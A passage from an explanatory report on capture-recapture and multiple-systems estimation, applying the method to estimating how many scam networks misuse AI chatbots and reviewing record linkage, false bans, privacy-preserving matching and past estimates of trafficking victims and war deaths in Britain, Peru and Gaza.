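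Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, object that Link's argument uses only how the detected cases divide among the counts. They show that the ambiguity disappears in a likelihood that also includes the number of cases detected. This would hardly help in the example above, because we would expect 650 detected cases from either population. The populations differ in how much that number would vary if the whole exercise were repeated, with a standard deviation of about 12 for the smaller population and 18 for the larger. An analyst has only one such number and can't estimate the variation from it.

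Mao (2008) gave a more useful reply in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*. Link had written that without strong assumptions we can learn "essentially nothing" about the unseen cases from the counts. Mao calls this over-pessimistic because the counts set a minimum for the total. For the 650 cases that minimum is 853, the total in the first row of the table. No distribution of capture probabilities that reproduces the counts can give a lower total. Chao's formula gives a minimum of 813, which is also valid but less informative. The counts set no maximum. Mao and Lindsay had already shown that a genuine two-sided confidence interval is impossible without further assumptions, although a lower limit is possible.

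"At least 853" may be enough for a policymaker to justify more investigators, but not for an insurer who needs to know the worst case. Mao's minimum also assumes that each case has the same capture probability on every list, so it is no safer than Chao's bound when the lists come from a provider and a complaints office.

Link advised measuring the traits that make some individuals harder to detect. This is probably the best option for AI misuse, but the measured trait must separate careful cases from crude ones almost perfectly, and the lists must contain enough careful cases to produce matches.

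### Cases that a list cannot reach

Some cases have no chance of appearing on a particular list. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no data on how the model is used, so this misuse can't appear on a list compiled from a provider's logs. Maras, in *AI crime*, describes models reportedly built for cybercrime that run on private servers and can work offline, which makes them harder to trace and detect. Lists compiled from complaints miss people who never realise that they were deceived.

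The estimate can still be accurate when one list can't include some of the cases. Suppose another 1,000 networks ran a model themselves, in addition to the 2,000 that used the provider's chatbot. The provider's list still has 400 networks, and 30 of those are also in the complaints. But the complaints now include some of the self-hosted networks, and the estimate depends on how many.

| Share of self-hosted networks in the complaints | Length of the complaints list | Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
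|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 2,000 |
| 3% | 180 | 2,400 |
| 7.5% | 225 | 3,000 |
| 15% | 300 | 4,000 |

At 7.5 per cent, the estimate is correct for all 3,000 networks, even though the provider could never have found a third of them. Complaints then cover both kinds of network equally well, which satisfies the fourth condition for the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. At 0 per cent, the estimate is correct only for the 2,000 networks that used the provider's chatbot. At 3 per cent it falls between the two totals, and at 15 per cent it is larger than both.

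If the analyst knows which model each network used, they can remove the self-hosted networks from the complaints, and the estimate then clearly applies to the provider's own users. They could estimate the self-hosted networks separately, using lists that can include them, such as complaints and news reports. But records often omit the model, as many entries in the incident databases do.

The estimate is too high when the cases that are hard for one source to find are easier for the other. Suppose both sources can reach 1,000 networks, only the provider can reach another 500 because their victims notice nothing, and only complaints can reach a further 500 because they host their own model. If the provider finds 20 per cent of the networks it can reach and complaints cover 10 per cent of those they can reach, the lists have 300 and 150 networks, with 20 in common. The estimate is then 2,250,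 although there are only 2,000 networks. Heterogeneity has the opposite effect, lowering the estimate, when the same cases are hard for both sources to find.

A network that hosts its own model and deceives people without their noticing may have no chance of appearing on any list. Adding 600 or 600,000 such networks to the population would change none of the counts and therefore none of the estimates. No statistical model can correct for this, and only a new kind of source, such as a survey of the public, might find some of them. Link notes that analysts usually dismiss the problem by saying that they are estimating only the observable part of the population. Estimating only that part is reasonable if the published figure is labeled that way.

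Cases with a tiny chance of detection are almost as troublesome as those with none. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) explain why in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, using an estimator that counts each detected case as 1 divided by its chance of being on at least one list. A case with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as 1,000 cases if it is detected and as none if it isn't. If these chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimator's expected squared error would be infinite, even if the analyst knew the exact chance for every detected case.

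Johndrow and colleagues therefore propose to count only the cases whose chance of being on at least one list is above a stated threshold. The resulting figure varies much less than a direct estimate of the full total, and is often closer to that total. But the threshold makes it harder to track misuse over time, because better detection can move more cases above it. In the example of crude and careful cases, a careful case has about a 4 per cent chance of being on at least one of the two lists, so a threshold of 5 per cent leaves only the 1,000 crude cases to count. If each source detected 3 per cent of careful cases instead of 2, that chance would rise to about 6 per cent, and the number of cases above the threshold would double to 2,000 without any change in the amount of misuse.

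## Matching records across sources and removing false ones

The estimates so far have mostly assumed exact linkage, meaning that the analyst knows which records describe the same network. Exact linkage is especially hard for AI misuse because the sources record different things. A provider's logs record an account's email address, payment method and conversations. A complaint describes a victim's loss and typically includes the name the scammer used, a website, and the bank account or cryptocurrency wallet that received the money. A news article describes an event and often leaves out the details that would identify the people behind it. An analyst can match two records only if they share a detail, for instance if a network had the chatbot write the website that a victim later names.

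### Exact and probabilistic matching

The simplest rule is exact matching, which links two records only if all their common fields agree. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) also describes a looser rule that allows a set number of fields to disagree, and scores that measure how different two spellings are. To save time, analysts often compare only records that already agree on one field, such as the month, but they then miss matches where one record has the wrong month.

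Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a probabilistic method in 1969 that is still widely used, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016). It measures how much more common an agreement is among true matches than among other pairs. Suppose that 60 per cent of true matches between the provider's list and the complaints share a website, and that one in 10,000 other pairs also do because unrelated networks sometimes rent the same ready-made site. A shared website is then 6,000 times as common among true matches. If the type of scam agrees for 90 per cent of true matches and 30 per cent of other pairs, that agreement is three times as common among true matches. A pair that agrees on both gets a ratio of 6,000 × 3 = 18,000.

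That evidence is less conclusive than it sounds, because 400 networks on one list and 150 on the other make 60,000 possible pairs, of which only 30 are true matches. There are about 2,000 wrong pairs for every right one, so the odds in favour of the match are 18,000 to 2,000, a probability of 90 per cent.

| What agrees | True matches | Other pairs | Chance that a pair is a match |
|---|---|---|---|
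| Website and type of scam | 16.2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Website only | 1.8 | 4.2 | 30% |
| Type of scam only | 10.8 | about 18,000 | 0.06% |
| Neither | 1.2 | about 42,000 | 0.003% |

Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two cut-offs. The analyst links pairs above the upper cut-off, rejects pairs below the lower and sends those in between to a human reviewer. Here the analyst might link the first row, reject the last two and send the six pairs in the second row to the reviewer. Even if the reviewer makes no mistakes, this gives only about 20 links and an estimate of about 3,000, because the other 12 true matches are among the nearly 60,000 rejected pairs with no website in common.

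Linking every pair that shares a website gives 24 links and an estimate of 2,500. Six of those links are false, but they make up for six of the missed ones, so the estimate is closer to the true 2,000. The Lincoln-Petersen formula uses only the number of matches, so it doesn't matter which ones they are. *A General Framework for Multiple-Recapture Estimation that Incorporates Linkage Error Correction* (Zult, de Wolf and colleagues, 2021) gives an artificial example in which four of five links are wrong and the count is still exactly right. An analyst can't rely on errors cancelling out like this, but should aim to get the number of matches right, which is not quite the same as making each link as certain as possible.

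Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the fields are independent, which *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps* (2025) lists as a key assumption of the method. If all the unrelated networks that rent the same site also run the same scam, agreement on the scam adds little evidence beyond agreement on the site, and the chance in the first row falls from 90 to 73 per cent.

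### From many records to one case

Before comparing the lists, the analyst has to reduce each one to cases. A network with 50 accounts and 30 complainants should be one entry on each list. Suppose the analyst wrongly splits 50 of the 150 networks in the complaints in two because each used two bank accounts, which increases the list to 200 entries. The provider's list includes 10 of those 50 networks. If both halves of each can be matched, the overlap rises from 30 to 40 and the estimate is still 2,000. But linkage methods often allow each record only one match, as *FlexRL* (2026) does. The second halves then go unmatched, so the overlap stays at 30 and the estimate rises to 400 × 200 / 30, or about 2,670.

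Decisions about which pairs of records match can also contradict each other. A complaint might share a website with one account and a wallet with another, although the two accounts have nothing in common. Merging all connected records could make several gangs that use the same money launderer look like one network.

*Bayesian Propagation of Record Linkage Uncertainty into Population Size Estimation* (Sadinle, 2018) avoids contradictions by dividing all the records into groups at once. It uses 2,089 reports from three organisations of civilians killed in San Salvador during El Salvador's civil war. One list contains duplicates because several relatives reported the same victim. Sadinle ruled out pairs of reports with very different names, which reduced almost 2.2 million pairs to 699 possible matches. When Sadinle decided on each pair separately instead, every run produced between 84 and 156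 contradictions.

Public incident databases already do some of this grouping. By 2025, the AI Incident Database had sorted more than 3,000 reports into just over 750 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues. But a single entry can cover anything from one case to thousands. Mengesha and colleagues found that the 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from three entries that summarised broad warnings or statistics. An analyst would have to drop such entries, because they don't identify individual cases to match.

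### How errors change the total

Linkage errors shift the estimate by as much as chance does, but longer lists don't eliminate them. False records, such as a record of a dating agency that the provider mistook for a scam, are a separate problem.

| Error in the running example | Estimate with the error | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst misses 10 of the 30 true matches | 3,000 | 2,000 |
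| The analyst adds 10 false matches | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 80 of the provider's 400 records are false and match nothing | 2,000 | 1,600 |

In the last row, only 320 of the provider's 400 records are real, so the correct figure is 320 × 150 / 30 = 1,600. The estimate is too high by a factor of 400 / 320, the reciprocal of the share of records that are real. Ecologists know this problem from genetic samples, where a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

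Real records that a source misses do not cause this problem. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* tests two search programs against a complete index of the same computer-checked proof. One program found 16 per cent of the true uses and gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number. The other found 45 per cent and gave an estimate 1.14 times the true number. These ratios are the reciprocals of the share of each program's results that were correct, 82 and 87 per cent.

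False records distort the estimate less if they match as often as real ones. A legitimate business that triggers the provider's software and angers customers may appear on both lists. Suppose 6 of the 80 false records match mistaken complaints. The correct figure is then 320 × 144 / 24 = 1,920, slightly below the estimate of 2,000.

Linkage errors, like a wrong odds ratio, matter more when the lists overlap little. Gerritse, Bakker and van der Heijden (2017) tested this in *The impact of linkage errors and erroneous captures*, using the two groups of foreign nationals in the Netherlands. They supposed that half of the people who were only on the police list were really on the population register too. On that assumption, the estimate of 74,465 for Afghans, Iraqis and Iranians was 12 per cent too high. For Poles, whose lists overlapped far less, correcting the errors reduced the estimate from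 201,552 to 70,278. The running example has a similarly small overlap, and the same test reduces its estimate from 2,000 to about 670.

An unmatched record could also be on a list by mistake. If half of the Poles who were only on the police list didn't belong to the population, the corrected figure would be 122,100. So an analyst needs to know both how many records are unmatched and why.

Even careful matching with good data leaves errors. After the 2000 census, the United States estimated how many people it had missed by matching the census against a separate survey. For the U.S. Census Bureau's *Evaluation of Matching Error*, experienced staff repeated the matching from scratch in areas with about 70,000 housing units, and an analyst settled any disagreements. Only 0.46 per cent of the survey's cases changed category. But the original staff had missed far more matches than they had wrongly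 made, so the errors did not cancel, and they inflated the national estimate by 483,938 people. Those staff had names, addresses and follow-up interviews, whereas people matching records of AI misuse cannot interview a scam network to check whether it is the one in a complaint.

### Correcting the overlap with a hand-checked sample

Ding and Fienberg (1994), in *Dual system estimation of census undercount in the presence of matching error*, proposed a model that corrects for both missed and false matches. The analyst estimates how often each error occurs by having skilled staff rematch a sample of records. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* gives a simpler version:

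*total = (size of A × size of B) / (observed matches + missed matches − false matches)*

Suppose the analyst finds 22 matches between the provider's list and the complaints, which gives an estimate of about 2,730. Reviewers then randomly sample 100 of the provider's 400 networks and search the complaints thoroughly for each. They find three missed matches and one false one. Scaling up to all 400 networks gives 12 missed matches and 4 false ones, so the corrected overlap is 22 + 12 − 4 = 30 and the estimate falls to 2,000.

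The correction is uncertain because it depends on four errors in a sample of 100. The standard error is about 310 when the overlap is known exactly. With this correction it is about 560, which gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 900 to 3,100. In the paper's simulations, where reviewers checked 10 or 20 per cent of one list, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, but its standard error was about two to five times that of an estimate with perfect linkage.

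The reviewers also need better evidence than the original linkage used, or they will repeat its mistakes. Gerritse and colleagues could not use this kind of correction because the police list was missing at least one matching field for 37 per cent of the unmatched people. Scam complaints probably have even more missing information.

With three or more lists, a missed match can also lower the estimate. For this case, Zult and colleagues use the rematched sample to correct the count for each capture history. The analyst can then fit any of the usual log-linear models to the corrected counts.

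Some methods avoid hand-checking. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) estimates linkage accuracy from the number of links each record has. For example, if the other list has no duplicates, a record with two links must have at least one false link. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) estimates the total from the parameters of the linkage model without sorting pairs into matches and non-matches. Both replace the reviewers' evidence with assumptions about how matches and non-matches behave. For AI misuse, nobody has yet measured even how often unrelated networks share a website.

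### Carrying the uncertainty into the interval

An interval for the total is too narrow if it treats the links between records as certain. Sadinle instead produces many plausible ways of linking the records, estimates the total for each one and averages the results. In one illustration, a list has three people called Pedro Garcia who died on different dates in 1980, and a second list has one Pedro Garcia with only the year of death. Different linkages pair him with different people, or with nobody, in proportion to how plausible each option is. The spread of the resulting totals includes the uncertainty about the links.

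For San Salvador, this gave an estimate of 13,432 killings, with a 99 per cent interval from 5,627 to 25,404. Uncertainty about which lists depended on each other accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, and uncertainty about the links for only 12 per cent. The links added so little uncertainty because the Salvadoran records had names, dates and places, which made the number of different victims in them almost certain, between 1,892 and 1,906. But in the example with the hand-checked sample, uncertainty about the links makes up about 68 per cent of the variance. Averaging can't correct a linkage model that consistently finds too few matches, because every version of the linkage will have the same fault.

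### Appeals as a check on false bans

To remove false records, an analyst needs to know how often a provider bans the wrong people. Users can appeal a ban, and Anthropic publishes the results. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

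| | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

If Anthropic's reviewers always decide appeals correctly, the error rate of bans is probably between 0.37 and 10.6 per cent. The lower figure is the share of all bans that reviewers overturn. It equals the error rate only if every wrongly banned user appeals, and many probably don't. The higher figure is the share of appeals that succeed. It equals the error rate only if wrongly and rightly banned users are equally likely to appeal, and wrongly banned users are probably more likely to. If reviewers were always right and one in ten wrongly banned users appealed in the first half of 2026, about 420,000 bans, or 3.7 per cent, were wrongful.

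Reviewers also make mistakes, so the count of overturned bans leaves out the wrongful bans they uphold. The success rate of appeals roughly tripled between the two periods, which could mean that bans became less accurate, reviewers became more lenient or different kinds of users appealed. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by the reason for the ban.

For a list of scam networks, an analyst would need the error rate among bans for scams and the share of networks in which every ban was a mistake. If 10.6 per cent of the 400 networks were false and matched nothing, the estimate would fall from 2,000 to about 1,790. Missing a few matches could change the estimate more, but the figure for scams alone might be quite different from 10.6 per cent.

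### Matching without exchanging identities

Privacy law and companies' own policies limit what providers can tell each other about their users. One partial solution is hashing, which turns an email address or phone number into a fixed string of characters that nobody can directly reverse. Two companies can then compare the strings instead of the original details. But anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for matches, so plain hashing protects phone numbers poorly. Changing a single letter also produces a completely different string, which rules out the approximate comparisons that probabilistic matching relies on.

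Private set intersection gives better protection. In one common version, each company scrambles its identifiers with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so the same identifier gets the same code from both companies. If they also shuffle the codes, they can learn how many identifiers they have in common without learning which ones. The Lincoln-Petersen formula needs only that number, provided that each network has one identifier that both companies hold. But nobody can then check the matches by hand.

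Sadinle suggests another arrangement, in which a small trusted team links the full records and passes on only the resulting groups, without names or other identifying details. The team can match records approximately and check the matches by hand, but the companies would have to agree on a team and have the legal right to give it their data.

Companies already share some information about child sexual exploitation through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. Members upload "signals" such as web addresses, image hashes and account information, and other members check them against their own services. Each exchange must be legal, and the signal must be necessary and proportionate to the suspected violation. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, members shared 983,602 signals that year, but only 6,941 were account information. Another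 5,641 concerned AI-related content, all of them web addresses from social media companies, most commonly links to services that create fake nude images.

Lantern does not publish the overlap between its members' lists. Its 2025 report counts about 31,500 accounts that members acted against because of a signal, and the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* counts 102,082 for the year before. Both figures exclude action by the member that uploaded the signal. In multiple-systems estimation, these cases are successful referrals. An analyst could use them to help remove referrals from an overlap, but they don't show how many accounts two companies found independently.

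In one sextortion case, signals from Meta matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. The Tech Coalition plans to have members record such matches in 2026. To estimate a total from them, an analyst would also need to know how many cases each company had found, including the ones it never shared.

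## How published estimates of slavery and war deaths have held up

Governments and truth commissions have used multiple-systems estimation to count trafficking victims and war deaths, and critics have had years to examine the results. Some of their checks are internal, using only the lists behind the estimate, for instance by fitting another model or leaving out a list. Outside validation compares the estimate with a figure obtained by other means for the same population and period. An estimate can pass every internal check and still be wrong, because the checks use the same lists and usually rely on the same identifying assumption.

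### The British estimate for 2013

Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, estimated the number of potential trafficking victims in the United Kingdom in 2013. The National Crime Agency had identified 2,744 of them from the national referral system, its own intelligence and a request for information that 37 police forces and four charities answered. They were called "potential" victims because those known from intelligence had not been formally assessed.

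Silverman sorted the records into six lists by type of source, then merged the agency's own list into the police list. This left lists from local authorities (94 people), charities and other non-governmental organisations (567), the police (1,169), government bodies such as the Border Force (807) and the general public (336). Only 221 people were on more than one list, and seven were on three or more. Applying the two-list formula to each pair of lists shows little agreement between them.

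| Pair of lists | People on both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 18 | 2,961 |
| Local authorities and police | 21 | 5,233 |
| Charities and police | 68 | 9,747 |
| Police and government bodies | 81 | 11,647 |
| Local authorities and government bodies | 5 | 15,172 |
| Charities and government bodies | 25 | 18,303 |
| Public and government bodies | 8 | 33,894 |
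| Public and police | 11 | 35,708 |
| Public and charities | 1 | 190,512 |
| Public and local authorities | 0 | none |

Silverman began with a log-linear model of independent lists and added interactions one at a time as long as the AIC improved, then dropped one that was far from statistically significant. The final model had six of the ten possible interactions. Local authorities tended to record the same people as charities and the police, perhaps because they refer children to each other. Charities and government bodies tended to record different people, perhaps because some charities are reluctant to share information with the authorities.

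The model estimated a total of 11,313 people, with a 95 per cent interval of 9,918 to 13,046, which the government published as 10,000 to 13,000. About 8,600 of them were on no list. Silverman called the findings tentative and warned that some people might appear twice under different records, which would make the total slightly too high. The range still became a standard figure in British policy and contributed to the debates that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

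### The dispute over the interval

In a longer 2015 article, Silverman and two colleagues reported six analyses that used different combinations of lists. All six totals were between 10,900 and 11,500. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues argued in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019) that this stability was misleading, for two reasons.

First, the procedure uses the same data twice, to choose the interactions and then to calculate an interval as if that choice were certain. When Whitehead and colleagues kept all ten interactions, the estimate hardly changed, at 11,233, but the interval ran from 6,155 to 20,761, more than four times as wide as the published one. They also tried the original procedure on simulated data with a known total, and found that its 95 per cent intervals could contain that total as little as 39.1 per cent of the time.

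Their other objection is that all the British models set every three-way interaction to 1. With five lists, the data can in principle test this, but only seven people appear on three or more lists, which is far too few for a useful test. In *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020) compare the original model with one that includes two three-way interactions.

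| | Original model | With two three-way interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 11,313 | 5,552 |
| 95 per cent interval | 9,889–13,063 | 4,407–7,485 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 127.6 | 123.6 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 198.6 | 224.2 |

(The interval for the original model differs slightly from Silverman's because it comes from the 2015 article.) AIC favours the smaller total and BIC the larger one, and the two intervals don't overlap.

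The 2020 article was a rejoinder to *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020) by Vincent, Bales and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the British and Dutch estimates. By the critics' account, Vincent and colleagues defended the method as widely accepted and said that the critics' reasoning would disqualify the whole field of statistical modelling. They also objected that the critics' simulations should have set the four interactions that Silverman left out to 1. Whitehead and colleagues answered that a sound procedure should work whatever the true interactions are. They added that wide acceptance proves little, since drug researchers had used a similar two-stage procedure for more than twenty years before a 1989 paper showed that its intervals could contain the true value as little as 56 per cent of the time.

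The critics were right about the first objection. Silverman himself, with Chan and Vincent, later ran a simulation in which intervals that ignored the choice of model contained the true total only 61.4 per cent of the time. They developed a correction that repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of model, on many resampled versions of the data. It widened the British interval to 9,300–14,300. The corrected intervals contained the true total about 90 per cent of the time in the one example they simulated.

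That correction doesn't address the three-way interactions, because every resampled version still sets them to 1. Whitehead and colleagues say they have never seen an explanation of a three-way interaction that a non-statistician could judge, and conclude that the method is "irredeemably flawed". That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which shows that these five lists aren't enough to tell whether the total was nearer 5,500 or 11,300. Lists with more overlap might have been enough.

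Dutch estimates raise similar doubts. Whitehead and colleagues point to two estimates of the number of trafficking victims in the Netherlands in 2014. One was 17,812, with an interval from 14,026 to 23,874. The other was 7,840, with an interval from 7,040 to 8,450, and came from a model that also used the victims' age, gender and type of exploitation. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

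### The general public's list

Silverman returned to the British data in 2019 and fitted all 1,024 models that the ten interactions allow. Most of the models gave totals close to the original estimate, but a second group gave much higher totals, and the model with the best BIC was in that group. Two Bayesian methods also gave higher totals.

| Method | All five lists | Without the public's list |
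|---|---|---|
| Averaging over many models of dependence | 23,000 (10,400–33,300) | 11,400 (9,500–13,500) |
| Latent-class model | 22,000 (15,100–35,200) | 12,000 (10,100–14,500) |

The high totals disappear when the general public's list is left out. Only 20 of the 336 people on that list were on any other, which gives a total of about 40,800 under the two-list formula. The small overlap could mean that the public reports different people from everyone else or that most victims are hidden, and a model's total is higher under the second explanation.

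Silverman suspected a third explanation, that reports from the public often lack the details needed to match them with other records. If so, linkage errors make the recorded overlap too small, and leaving out the list is sensible. In 2019 he proposed a new Bayesian method, which gave 13,200 with all five lists (interval 11,700 to 15,100), and called the high totals "almost certainly spurious". He may well be right, but he based this judgment on knowledge of how the public reports cases, and no outside figure confirms it.

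### Testing the method on known victims

In the test described earlier, Binette and Steorts treated one list at a time as the whole population. In the British data, for example, the local authorities' list had 94 people, of whom 18 were also on the charities' list, 21 were on the police list, and two were on both. The two-list formula gives 18 × 21 / 2 = 189, about twice the true number of 94. The same calculation for three other lists gives mixed results.

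| List treated as the population | True number | Lists used for the estimate | Matches | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities | 94 | charities, police | 2 | 189 |
| Charities | 567 | police, government bodies | 5 | 340 |
| Government bodies | 807 | charities, police | 5 | 405 |
| Police | 1,169 | charities, government bodies | 5 | 1,102 |

Binette and Steorts applied more elaborate models to all the remaining lists for 11 such populations from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. The corrected version of Silverman's method did best. Its intervals contained the true number 90 per cent of the time, and its estimates were typically about 16 per cent too low. Binette and Steorts call the results "highly encouraging".

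The test has a known answer, which makes it stronger than comparing models with one another, but it is still an internal check because it includes only people whom at least one organisation found. No organisation found the 8,600 people in the hidden cell, and the lists may overlap quite differently among victims who are that well hidden. Binette and Steorts acknowledge this limit.

Their other checks were less favourable to the British interval. The corrected method keeps an interaction only if it passes a test of statistical significance. Its developers' threshold gives an interval of about 10,000 to 15,000, but a very slightly stricter one gives about 10,000 to 30,000. Binette and Steorts also recalculated the estimate as if the cases had arrived one at a time in random order. With a few cases more or fewer than the actual 2,744, the interval often widened to roughly 11,000 to 33,000, or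 4 to 12 times the number of known victims. They conclude that the narrow interval "appears to be a fluke", and recommend that users of the method report how the result changes with such choices.

### Rival totals and later referrals

No one has counted Britain's trafficking victims directly, so the best available check on an estimate is another estimate made by a different method. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) lists five for the country.

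| Year of estimate | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Multiple-systems estimation | 10,000–13,000 |
| 2014 | Extrapolation from surveys in other countries | 8,300 |
| 2018 | Extrapolation from surveys in other countries | 136,000 |
| 2018 | Software that analysed one region's police logs, scaled up to the country | 99,469 |
| 2023 | Extrapolation from surveys in other countries | 122,000 |

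The three survey-based totals come from Walk Free, an anti-slavery organisation. It surveys households in countries where slavery is common and uses a model of vulnerability to predict figures for the rest. It changed that model between editions, so the rise from 8,300 to 136,000 doesn't measure a rise in slavery. Walk Free also counts forced marriage, which the 2013 lists of trafficking victims were not meant to cover.

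None of these totals can confirm or refute the 2013 estimate. The figure of 8,300 appears close to it, but the same organisation's 2018 estimate was sixteen times as high.

Official referrals of potential victims also look like strong evidence against the 2013 estimate. There were 552 in 2009, 17,004 in 2023, 19,125 in 2024 and more than 23,000 in 2025. The authorities now hear of more potential victims in a year than the estimated total for 2013, which included hidden victims.

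But the later referrals cover a different population. The original estimate was based mainly on cases of foreign women trafficked for sex, according to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's review. By 2017 the Home Office distinguished 17 types of modern slavery, and a growing share of the people referred are British. Referrals also include people exploited abroad. Public bodies and charities have put more effort into finding victims since the 2015 Act, so referrals could have risen even if the number of victims had not.

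To refute the estimate, someone would have to identify more than 13,000 people who were victims in Britain in 2013 under the definition used then. But the referrals do show that 10,000 to 13,000 is not a usable figure for the present. According to the review, any new estimate will probably be much larger.

Official advice on repeating the exercise is divided. In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics said "we currently recommend that the method should not be repeated", citing changes in the data sources and problems with the statistical model. The 2025 review calls multiple-systems estimation the most cost-efficient and least biased method for the country as a whole, and recommends a new estimate every three years. Researchers at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab wrote the review, and Silverman was at the same institute when he published his 2019 analysis. Calling the method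 "least biased" is a bold claim, because nobody has been able to compare its British result with the true number.

A new estimate isn't possible with the current referral data. Since 2019 the Home Office has merged multiple referrals of the same person into one record without keeping all the sources, which removes the overlap that the method relies on.

### Subtracting one group of victims from another in Peru

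Peru's truth commission estimated in 2003 that the internal conflict of 1980 to 2000 had killed 69,280 people, with an interval from 61,007 to 77,552. It attributed about 46 per cent of the deaths to Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, and about 30 per cent to the state. This was highly controversial politically, because the state was responsible for most of the deaths that human rights groups had documented before then.

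The statisticians had three lists: testimonies to the commission, records of the national ombudsman, and records of human rights organisations. The ombudsman and the organisations had concentrated on abuses by the state, and their records contained few victims of Shining Path. In many places, the lists overlapped too little to estimate Shining Path's victims directly, so the statisticians estimated the victims of all perpetrators together and subtracted their estimate for the state.

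A simplified example with two lists shows what this relies on. Suppose the state and the guerrillas each killed 1,000 people. The commission documents 30 per cent of the state's victims, or 300 people. A human rights group independently documents 20 per cent of them, or 200 people, but none of the guerrillas' victims. The two lists then share 60 people, and the estimate for the state is 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000, which is correct. The estimate for the guerrillas depends on how many of their victims the commission documents.

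| Share of guerrilla victims the commission documents | Commission's list | Estimate for both groups | Guerrilla victims after subtraction (true number 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 450 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 30% | 600 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 45% | 750 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Subtraction gives the right answer only if the commission was equally good at documenting both kinds of victim. The lists can't show whether it was, because the human rights group recorded no guerrilla victims to compare with the commission's.

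In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón published a reanalysis that estimated each perpetrator's victims directly. He got a total of about 48,000 deaths, with the state responsible for more than Shining Path. Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had both worked on the 2003 study, rejected his findings and defended the subtraction. Their main objection was that a direct estimate needs Shining Path victims who appear on more than one list, and there were very few. The 2003 study had used subtraction for the same reason.

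The two sides therefore disagreed more about which weakness was worse than about the records. Rendón's approach doesn't assume equal documentation, but it relies on a handful of matches. It is also likely to give too low a figure if the few Shining Path victims on other lists were the best-known ones, because the commission was more likely to hear about them too.

Later in 2019 Manrique-Vallier, Ball and David Sulmont added a large register of victims that the Peruvian government had published in 2006. They fitted a latent-class model to seven lists and estimated about 58,000 deaths. They saw this as confirming and refining the commission's findings, although their estimate is below the commission's interval. This is a better check than fitting another model to the old records, because it uses new ones, but it still estimates unrecorded deaths from overlaps between lists. The total also remains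 sensitive to the method. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy's three-list analysis, described earlier, gave estimates from about 52,000 to 122,000 deaths, depending on a single setting.

### A household survey in Gaza

There is an outside estimate for Gaza. In *The Lancet* in 2025, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues compared three lists of people killed: hospital records, families' online reports to the health ministry, and social media obituaries. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Dulce Rubio and colleagues' estimate for the same months, described earlier, was 59,441.

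In the Gaza Mortality Survey, run by Michael Spagat and colleagues, interviewers visited 2,000 households around the turn of 2025 and asked what had happened to each person who had lived there before the war. The survey did not use the lists of the dead, so referrals between lists or mistakes in matching them could not affect it.

The survey covers six more months than the lists, so their totals aren't directly comparable. One way to allow for this is to compare each total with the health ministry's count at the end of the same period.

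| | Overlapping lists | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| End of period | 30 June 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Estimated violent deaths | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) |
| Ministry's count at that date | 37,877 | 45,805 |
| Estimate divided by count | 1.70 | 1.64 |

If the ministry missed the same share of deaths throughout, the survey implies about 62,200 violent deaths by the end of June 2024, with a range from 52,600 to 71,800. Both estimates from the lists fall within that range. An estimate of 40,000 or 100,000 would have fallen outside it, so the agreement supports the method. The survey is not precise enough to show which of the two estimates is better.

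The agreement is good evidence that the total is roughly right, but both estimates could be too low for the same reason. When an entire family died, nobody was left to answer an interviewer, and there may have been nobody to fill in the ministry's form or post an obituary either.

The success of the Gaza estimate does not show that the British estimate is sound. The ministry had already counted more than half of the estimated deaths in Gaza, but the British authorities knew of only about a quarter of the estimated victims, so a wrong assumption about the hidden cell could distort the British estimate more. Most families also want a relative's death recorded, whereas traffickers try to hide their victims, much as people who misuse AI try to hide what they do.

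## Random audits and surveys as a source independent by design

An AI provider can check its own detection with a source that, like the household survey in Gaza, doesn't depend on existing lists. In a random audit, the provider draws accounts at random, with known probabilities, and has someone inspect them. The auditors set those probabilities themselves, which nobody can do for bans, complaints or news reports.

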